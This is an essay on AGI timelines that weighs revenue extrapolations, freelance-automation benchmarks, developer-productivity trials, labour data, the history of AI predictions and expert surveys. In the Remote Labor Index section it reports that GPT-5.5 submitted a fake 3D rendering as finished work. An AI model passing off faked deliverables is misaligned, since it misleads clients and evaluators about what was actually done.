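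Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can go. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power hardly affected productivity figures. Factory owners who switched to it gained little until they rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Applying a method can be slow too. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because mistakes on the road are dangerous and developers could expand the driving only a little in each round. Organisations also leave much of their knowledge unwritten, so an AI may have to learn each workplace separately.

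Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expected AI to have slow effects even if models improved rapidly, so in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they were puzzled that interest in their essay rose after GPT-5 disappointed people. They also warned against confusing access with use. Almost a year after ChatGPT added reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using them on any given day.

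They still hold this view, and they now put more weight on how fast models are improving. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) agreed that AGI is already here in one sense, because today's models could transform the economy once people remove the barriers to using them, perhaps over a couple of decades. He thought AI with humanlike creativity was still a very long way off. In November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation to study these barriers. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of social change will depend more on people and organisations.

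One weakness in the comparison with electricity is that a dynamo could not redesign the factory around it, while an AI system that matched skilled people at nearly all cognitive work could do much of the redesigning. Employers could bring it in much as they bring in a new colleague, and new companies could use it without having to change old habits. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) argues that the whole dispute depends on whether AI will eventually cover the full range of human abilities, including managing other AIs.

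Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits come from outside the technology. Medical trials can need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years, however good the drug's designer was. Their argument is convincing for medicine but much less so for bookkeeping or advertising. They also concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. Their argument is therefore strongest for systems that fall short of AGI, and it is little help in predicting when AGI will arrive.

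### Erdil's revenue extrapolation

*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gives a median estimate, as of April 2025, of about 20 years until remote work is fully automated, and a 30% chance that this happens within ten. Remote work excludes manual jobs, so automating all of it is close to what most forecasters mean by AGI.

He first estimated how much money such a system would earn. Wages make up about 60% of American GDP, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. Scaling this up to the world gives $30 trillion, which he cut to $20 trillion because poorer countries have fewer such jobs. He then used Nvidia's revenue to track spending on AI. That revenue was roughly $100 billion in 2024 and would have to grow 200-fold to reach $20 trillion, which takes 7.6 doublings. At one doubling a year, full automation would be seven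 or eight years away.

Erdil expects the growth to slow. He noted that Nvidia's annualised revenue had risen by about $20 billion every quarter since early 2023, so its percentage growth was already falling. He also pointed to internet companies, whose combined revenue rose from under $1 billion in 1990 to $800 billion in 2000 but has since doubled at most twice after inflation. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 30% longer than the one before, 7.6 doublings take about 21 years instead of 7.6.

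A second calculation uses computing power. Erdil estimates that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which makes about 10²⁵ for everyone alive. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together could perform 4 × 10²¹, about 1/2,500 of that total. He thought AI would need at least as much computing power as the people it replaced, and that 20 years of cheaper chips and huge investment would supply it. This timeline also assumes that growth slows. Epoch AI estimates that chip sales have recently grown 2.5-fold a year. If the world's AI computing power grew at that rate, it would match all human brains by about 2033.

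Extrapolating AI companies' revenue gives an earlier date than extrapolating Nvidia's. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. Erdil put the AI industry's 2025 revenue in the low tens of billions of dollars. If it started at $20 billion, annual revenue would reach $20 trillion in about six years at the 2024 growth rate and four and a half at the 2025 rate.

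Neither rate is likely to last that long. Part of the speed-up also comes from Anthropic's growing share of the total. OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined rate would have risen even if neither company had sped up. But Anthropic did speed up, roughly tripling its revenue in the first three months of 2026. Todd doubted that Anthropic could keep growing that fast, because there were not enough chips.

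Erdil's target of $20 trillion may be too high because, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, work usually becomes much cheaper once machines can do it. If competition pushed the price of AI labour down to a tenth of human wages, an AI industry that did all remote work would earn $2 trillion, which revenue would reach 3.3 doublings sooner than $20 trillion. Extrapolating revenue to the full wage bill could therefore give a date for automation that is years too late, even if the growth forecast were right.

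He expects the wider economy to take longer still. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives 2055–2060 as his median date for American economic growth above 5% a year, at least a decade after his date for remote work.

### Freelance projects done by agents

The Remote Labor Index tests more directly whether AI can do paid work. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 projects by 358 freelancers. The projects were worth $144,000 in total, and the median one took a professional 11.5 hours. They cover 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web applications, according to 新智元's Chinese report *AI打工大排行* (2026).

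An agent gets the client's brief and files and must deliver finished work. Human evaluators compare its work with the paid freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes the main figure, the automation rate, as the share of projects in which evaluators rate the AI's work at least as good as the human's.

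| System | Results published | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | First half of 2026 | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Mid-2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Mid-2026 | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, at high effort | November 2026 | 41.3% |

The figures up to mid-2026 are in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the later ones are in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

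Better models explain only part of the rise. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center added a second agent that examined the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. Fable 5 also had up to $150 to spend on each project, while the other models had $50. An employer could also add a reviewing agent and raise the budget, so the gains are real, but these changes make the trend a poor measure of the models alone.

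The odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose about 27-fold between October 2025 and November 2026. At that rate, the automation rate would pass 90% around the end of summer 2027. The remaining projects are probably harder than those that agents already complete, so this date is more likely to be too early than too late. Still, the test is no longer strong evidence for scepticism, as it was a year ago when the best agent failed 39 projects out of 40.

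AI systems were bad at judging the work. 新智元 reported that automated evaluators overrated GPT-5.5 by a factor of nearly three and Opus 4.8 by a factor of about two and a half. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake rendering, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D model and checking its geometry. If AI can't tell good work from bad, a company that automates the work still has to pay someone to check it. According to the same report, projects that take people longer were not reliably harder for AI, so METR's time horizons may not apply well to this kind of work.

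Freelance projects are also easier to hand over than most jobs, because the client has already written a brief and collected the files. To test work closer to ordinary employment, Epoch AI gave models its own staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra earned 65% of the available marks on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Work of that quality may be useful as a draft, but an employee who never did better would not keep the job. A month later Epoch AI tested six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, as Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*.

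### Whether AI makes programmers faster

For about a year, sceptics' favourite experiment was a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster (Dubach, 2026).

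We can infer little about late 2026 from the trial, because the tools have changed so much. METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. The original developers took 18% less time with AI this time, though the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

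METR considers these figures unreliable, and probably too low. Many developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks that METR assigned to be done without AI. Lower pay, at $50 an hour instead of $150, probably put some people off too. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a 6% speed-up overall, but 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help a lot. Developers probably held back tasks of this kind, which supports METR's view that the figures are too low. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concluded that recent models were speeding developers up materially.

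Faster coding has a limited effect on the whole job. Dubach estimates that writing code is 25–35% of software work, and Narayanan puts it at about a third. The rest is working out what customers need, planning, testing, and understanding the code well enough to answer for it. If AI did the coding instantly and nothing else changed, a team could produce at most about 50% more. A larger gain would require AI to take over the other two-thirds of the work, where success is harder to measure.

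### Jobs, layoffs and productivity

The American labour market shows no sign of mass replacement of workers. Berger (2026) reports in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* that unemployment fell to 4.03%, its lowest since January 2025, and that the share of people of prime working age with a job held steady at 80.7%. Employers cut 6,000 jobs overall, which Berger treats as ordinary monthly noise. He expects unemployment to keep falling while employment grows slowly.

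Employers attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, according to a Goldman Sachs count reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers usually lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month. Goldman also estimated that data-centre construction had added 319,000 jobs above the earlier trend.

Counts of layoffs attributed to AI depend on what employers choose to say. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at several companies that blamed AI for layoffs and found that all of them were under financial pressure, which made AI a convenient explanation to give investors. The newsletter *Show me the money* noted that employers blamed AI for 40% of the job cuts in May 2026, a month in which the economy added 172,000 jobs. AI's true effect on employment could also be larger than the layoffs suggest, because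 a company can stop hiring junior staff without announcing it.

Estimates of AI's effect on productivity across the economy lag well behind the models. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites one for August 2024, when 40% of American adults used generative AI but it assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125–0.875%. Both ends of that range assume that AI saves a quarter of the time wherever people use it, so the calculation is

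productivity gain ≈ share of hours that use AI × share of time saved in those hours

If AI now helped with 20% of working hours and still saved a quarter of the time, the gain would be about 5%. Spread over four years, that is a little over one percentage point a year. Such a gain would be large compared with normal productivity growth, but economists would struggle to separate it from the business cycle while it was happening. It could also leave unemployment unchanged if people spent the time saved on other work.

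### What slow change is evidence for

The survey milestones of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour (FAOL) concern what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them. AI could therefore reach either milestone while nearly everyone still had a job, so today's employment figures are weak evidence about when AI will reach them.

The same economic data can barely change a forecast of when AGI will arrive and roughly halve a forecast that AI will soon transform the economy. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose someone gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2029. She thinks the economy would have a 90% chance of looking as it does now if AGI were going to arrive by then, and a 98% chance if it were not. Seeing today's economy should lower her forecast only to 48%. Suppose she also gives a 50% chance to AI transforming the whole economy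 by 2029. She would expect more disruption by now if that were coming, so she thinks the economy would have a 30% chance of looking as it does now if it were, and a 95% chance if it were not. This forecast should fall to 24%.

The economic data also lag behind the technology. Employment in November 2026 mostly reflects decisions that companies made months earlier about models that have since been replaced. The best agent's automation rate on the Remote Labor Index rose from about 16% to 41% in the second half of the year, and no company could have reorganised around the newest model by then. The steady figures are therefore strong evidence against a transformation that has already begun or will come within a year or so, but weaker evidence about 2030.

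### Not capable yet, or not yet adopted

Slow change could mean that AI cannot do most jobs, or that it can but few employers have used it that way. These two explanations lead to different predictions.

| What to check | If AI is not capable yet | If AI is capable but few have adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| Real projects, with all the background a worker would have | Experts reject much of the work | Experts accept nearly all of it |
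| The companies that use AI most | Modest gains and a lot of checking | Very large gains over their rivals |
| New companies built around AI | They need about as many staff as older ones | They take customers with far fewer staff |
| Use of AI after a better model comes out | It jumps | It keeps growing at its old pace |
| The rent for AI chips | It stays far below the wages of people doing similar work | It rises towards those wages as early adopters compete for chips |

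Unemployment is missing from the table because both explanations allow it to stay low.

On the first check, the evidence favours "not capable yet". The best agent still fails at more than half of the freelance projects, where neither a manager's caution nor an outdated law limits its use, and no model has met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Unreliability is part of the reason. Narayanan's team found that the accuracy of leading models rose dramatically over about two years, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that fails at random needs supervision even on tasks it usually completes. Narayanan treats unreliability as one of the barriers to using a capable model, but by the usual definition an unreliable system is not yet AGI, because a skilled worker is reliable.

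Revenue fits the same explanation, at least for programming. Anthropic's sales tripled in a quarter in which it released a clearly better coding model, which suggests many customers had been waiting for the technology to improve. Better products, such as its coding agent, probably contributed too.

The price of computing power is harder to interpret. Todd estimated that if AI could fully replace a remote worker, chips would become so scarce that the rent on one would approach an American office worker's pay, about $50 an hour. In spring 2026 an H100, a widely used AI chip, rented for far less, about $2 an hour, but that price had just risen by 30% in four months after years of falling by about 30% annually.

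## How past predictions about AI turned out

People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, and the early predictions all failed, some of them badly. Most experts did not keep saying that AGI was about twenty years away, although many sceptics say they did and conclude that nobody should believe those who now say it is two or three years away. Since 2022, forecasters have mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

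### Simon and Minsky

In November 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, told a banquet of operations researchers that the world already had "machines that think, that learn, and that create" (published as Simon and Newell, *Heuristic Problem Solving*, 1958). He added that in a "visible future" machines would handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". Muehlhauser points out in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016) that Simon put no date on that prediction. But in the same talk Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and computers would write music that critics admired. He also predicted, in a passage quoted by Gigerenzer and Goldstein, that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs within ten years. A computer first beat the world chess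 champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline.

Simon's best-known prediction was that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date it to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960. Muehlhauser thinks that people exaggerate the prediction, because Simon also expected humans to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-movers, solving some unfamiliar problems and serving people face to face. This softens the prediction less than it seems to, because people can have a comparative advantage in a job that a machine does better, as long as the machine's lead is bigger elsewhere. Simon was still saying that machines would be able to do all work, even if using them would not always be economical, and by 1980 they were nowhere near able to do that.

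Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, predicted in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and that the problem of building AI would be "substantially solved".

Minsky may not have made an even bolder prediction attributed to him in 1970. *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years, but he denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. The reporter, Brad Darrach, also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described a robot as able to roam the moon for months when it could barely travel down a straight corridor. The 1967 passage is a safer example of early hype for sceptics to cite, because Minsky did write it.

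Part of the early optimism about AI came from chess. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, some researchers in the 1950s and 1960s believed that a program that captured the essence of great chess would also capture the core of human thought. They treated one difficult skill, with clear rules and a clear winner, as a guide to all the others. People who now infer from AI's success in mathematics that it will succeed in every other kind of expertise risk the same mistake. The risk is smaller today because the models that prove theorems can also write software and draft contracts, whereas a chess program could only play chess.

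### Whether AGI was always twenty years away

A few people did keep predicting that AI was roughly the same number of years away. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, to within a factor of 1.5. In 1962 he predicted 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years.

Computer scientists as a group were more cautious. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* describes a 1972 poll of 67 British and American researchers working in or near the field. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* lists their answers about how many years it would take machines to reach adult human intelligence: nobody chose five, one person chose ten, 16 chose twenty, 20 chose fifty and 26 chose more than fifty. The median answer was fifty years. Grace (2015) noted in *Michie and overoptimism* that this was longer than the median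 in almost all surveys of the following four decades. The fifty-year date passed in 2022, but the largest group, who chose more than fifty years, could still be right.

Muehlhauser found that after about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a prospect for the next couple of decades, partly because they remembered the earlier embarrassment. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to a narrow job such as configuring computer orders.

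The best-known evidence that people tend to predict human-level AI about twenty years ahead comes from Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). It uses a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint for a range and the year with a 50% chance for a probabilistic prediction. If the prediction was for a system slightly below or above human level, he used its date unchanged.

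The predicted arrival dates for AI were often fifty years apart. About a third of the predictions put AI 16 to 25 years after they were made: 21 of the 62 that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, and 13 of the 33 others. They concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert ones, and that both were indistinguishable from the 15 predictions that had already failed. The data did not support the joke that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

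Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts relied on a misread spreadsheet column. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the public data had no column for expertise. The column they used recorded how each person reached the prediction, and "expert authority" was one of eight possible entries. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and I. J. Good were each counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake, and Armstrong regrouped the predictions by the kind of person who made them.

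| Who made the prediction | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups are small, but they now look quite different. People who had chosen to work on AGI were the most likely to expect it within 25 years, and only about a quarter of other AI researchers expected it 10 to 25 years ahead. The similarity to failed predictions is also weak evidence. A prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had passed, so few of the failures could be long-range predictions.

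The database is also a poor sample of expert opinion. Muehlhauser traced about 70% of its predictions to three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit set of futurists from the 1990s, and the people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Apart from the 1972 poll, which had 63 answers, it contains only 11 predictions from before 1980. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimated that median predicted dates are less than a decade earlier in voluntary public statements than in surveys, and around two decades earlier among groups selected for optimism.

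Even if forecasters had always said AGI was twenty years away, that would prove less than sceptics suppose. If someone announces every year that AGI is near, whatever the evidence, this year's announcement is no reason to expect AGI either soon or late. We should ignore it and look at other evidence, such as what the machines can do.

### Forecasts since 2022

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people for forecasts about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Some were specialists in these fields, and others were superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting events, mostly in geopolitics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities they gave to AI advances that later happened.

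| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which forecasters had given a 2.3% chance. About one in 43 events given that probability should happen, so a single surprise could be bad luck. Four underestimates of AI progress are harder to attribute to luck, though they were not independent, because all four depended on how fast language models improved. The same forecasters were too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture, which suggests that their pessimism was specific to AI.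 Over all 38 questions settled so far, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended the current trend.

The Forecasting Research Institute followed the tournament with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has asked 339 experts for forecasts every month since June 2025. They include highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff at AI companies. In the first results, published as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave it more than 81%, and another quarter less than 30%. AI solved, or substantially helped to solve, such a problem ten months after the results came out.

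The experts, on average, gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario for overall AI progress by 2030, the one closest to what AI company leaders were predicting. They gave 28% to a "slow" scenario, in which AI improves little beyond its 2025 level. The slow scenario now looks very unlikely, because AI has already passed that level by a wide margin in mathematics and programming.

In March 2025, Benjamin Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he compared 18 months of progress with forecasts from LEAP and elsewhere, including his own.

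| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers: AI solves a major open mathematics problem | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Median LEAP expert: score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: the same score | 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025 |
| Todd: score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
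| Most forecasters: METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters: combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest miss is in the first row. In December 2024, more than a thousand researchers who had published at leading conferences gave a median estimate of about thirty years for AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems, and it took 21 months. Todd also did badly, giving it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making new discoveries.

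He gives two reasons for his other errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast progress halfway between the old trend and the new one, but AI stayed on the new trend. He also measured benchmark gains in percentage points when he should have used ratios. A rise from 2% to 4% is equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%, not one from 10% to 12%.

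Not every forecast was too low. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high. He and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

### How AI 2027 compares with events

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published a scenario with numbers attached to particular months, which made it much easier to grade than most predictions. Their median dates were later than the scenario's, so they expected events to run somewhat behind it. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July they had more data and put it at about 75%.

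The predictions behind that average varied a lot in accuracy. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace, including that personal assistants would be unreliable and little used, and that coding agents would begin to change programmers' work.

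In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, counting from its publication in April 2025, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, it would happen between about August 2027 and the end of 2028. But a single pace for everything is a crude measure. In February, AI's contribution to AI research was among the items that lagged. Nine months later, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculated that this contribution was five months ahead of the scenario.

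### Company leaders and short deadlines

Leaders of AI companies have made the boldest short-term predictions, and several have clearly failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one success among the five predictions it had settled by September. The failures include Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's claim that agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei's claim that AI would soon write 90% of code. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who was then working at Google, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The number of American radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023.

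Todd is more forgiving. He thinks company leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done quite well. Amodei's prediction fits this reading, at least for the keenest programmers, since Andrej Karpathy was leaving 80% of his coding to agents by December 2025. If the same adjustment applied to longer forecasts, a claim today of "AGI in two years" would mean two to six years. Nobody has tested the rule over spans that long, and it would have underestimated the wait for Simon's chess prediction, which took four times as long as he said to come true.

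### The sceptics' own forecasts

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has kept the most careful record of predictions by an AI sceptic. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel. He has graded them every New Year since and plans to continue until 2050. In many of them, he predicts that something will not happen before a given date, which makes them easy to check.

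Brooks was right that driverless cars would spread far more slowly than their makers promised in 2018. He also expected that, between 2023 and 2027, researchers would agree on a "next big thing" beyond the deep learning of that time, and the rise of large language models fits that well. He has sometimes been too pessimistic. He gave 2032 as the earliest date for a driverless taxi service that could pick up and drop off passengers anywhere in even a limited part of a major American city. Waymo has already come very close to that, although remote staff still help its cars when they get stuck.

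The deadlines for his predictions closest to AGI have not passed. He expected no AI with a continuous existence at the level of a mouse before 2030, and no robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog before 2048. He did not expect to live to see a robot that understands people as a six-year-old does. These predictions concern robots and lasting experience, so a language model's ability to prove theorems does not show that they were wrong.

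Gary Marcus's record is more uneven. His essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* came out in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's breakthrough in mathematics. Todd reports that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". But Marcus did better with his predictions for 2025, which were that there would be no AGI and that companies would endlessly hype agents that remained unreliable outside narrow uses.

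In 2022 Marcus also offered Musk a longer-term bet that by 2029 AI would manage no more than two of five tasks: following the plot of a film, understanding a novel, cooking in any kitchen, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and turning written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Musk did not accept. AI might now manage the proofs and the code by the deadline, but probably not the cooking.

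Counting correct predictions would make Marcus's and Brooks's records look better than they are. Someone who predicts every January that AGI will not arrive that year will be right every year until it does, but even seventy correct predictions would not help anyone prepare for its arrival. Sceptics have been better at predicting how slowly AI reaches streets and workplaces than at predicting what it will be unable to do. Williams, himself a sceptic, concedes that the record on AI's abilities seems to favour his opponents.

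### Who chooses what to grade

Each of these records depends on which predictions someone chose to include. The AI Forecast Ledger collects "the loudest" ones, which are likely to be extreme. The verdicts also depend on the grader. The only prediction the Ledger counts as a success is the Olympiad gold medal, which it credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky had given it a probability of only about 16%. That was a better forecast than the superforecasters' 2.3%, but he still thought it unlikely.

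Lifland and Kokotajlo graded a scenario they had helped to write, and the score depends on the method of averaging. They got about 65% by averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, though they explain why they think that is a worse guide. Williams mentions a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about the years to 2026, which has held up surprisingly well. This is evidence of skill, but we tend to remember forecasters who succeeded, and few people go back to the scenarios from 2021 that turned out badly.

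Whether a prediction about AI proved right can depend on how its target is defined. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. The institute has since announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems have probably matched them. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the institute compared improving AI systems with human forecasts from a single exercise in 2024. The objection is fair, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work and so has an interest in the answer.

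Timing introduces another bias. A forecast that AI will solve a certain problem by 2040 can be proved right at any time, but it can't be proved wrong until 2040. Anyone who grades long-range forecasts in 2026 will therefore find those that underestimated the pace of progress and miss most of those that overestimated it.

Forecasts for a fixed date that has passed avoid this problem, and their errors are milder. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a survey of forecasts for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, and about 13 points too low on a test of computer use. They were seven points too high on SWE-bench Verified, and they underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. It is fair to say that almost everyone underestimated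 progress in the longer forecasts, but people who looked only a year ahead did reasonably well.

### From benchmark scores to AGI dates

Most of the forecasts that proved too slow were about benchmarks, which leave out much of the mess of real work. The time horizons in *AI 2027* were nearly on schedule by a benchmark but far too optimistic by one comparison with everyday research. In early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found METR's 80% horizon growing at 1.04 times the pace of their intended curve, or 0.66 times that of a curve they had published by mistake. But when Naam compared the scenario with internal company data, its horizons were 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's.

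Good short-range forecasters disagree about the long run. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with forecasters' views about the risks facing humanity by 2100. The recent misses are still relevant to AGI. People who expected mathematics to remain too hard for AI until the 2050s presumably based that on a general view of how hard thinking is for machines, and they probably used the same view to date AGI. They have good reason to bring those dates forward, but a benchmark result is not enough to work out by how much.

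The tournament included a more direct question about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the specialists gave it 9%.

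## Surveys of researchers, and how the form of the question moves the date

Enthusiasts and sceptics both quote surveys of AI researchers, often the same survey. The 2023 survey, for example, gives 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is about tasks, and 2116 for full automation of labour (FAOL), which is about occupations. Anyone who sees only one of these dates will get a misleading idea of what the experts think.

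### Four rounds since 2016

The dates come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts has run four times. The 2017 paper *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reported the first round, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the third.

| Round | Respondents | Even odds of HLMI by | Even odds of FAOL by |
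|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

AI Impacts ran a fourth round in December 2024 and published it in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with a subtitle that describes advanced AI as "sooner than we thought". Even this round records what researchers believed before the advances of 2025 and 2026, and their forecast for mathematics proved far too slow. The 2023 round is the best for studying how the questions affect the answers, because it is the largest and an outside analyst has reworked its data in detail.

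The date researchers gave for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hardly changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two surveys. Yet the dates for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Most of those tasks were less than ten years away, so their dates had less room to move. Even so, researchers seem to have changed their minds much more about AI in general than about particular tasks.

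### Who answered

AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 15% took part. The results could be biased if people with unusual views were more likely to answer. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that, to limit this bias, the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and respondents were paid about $50. It also reports that 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found, in the journal version of the 2023 results, that most groups responded at similar rates.

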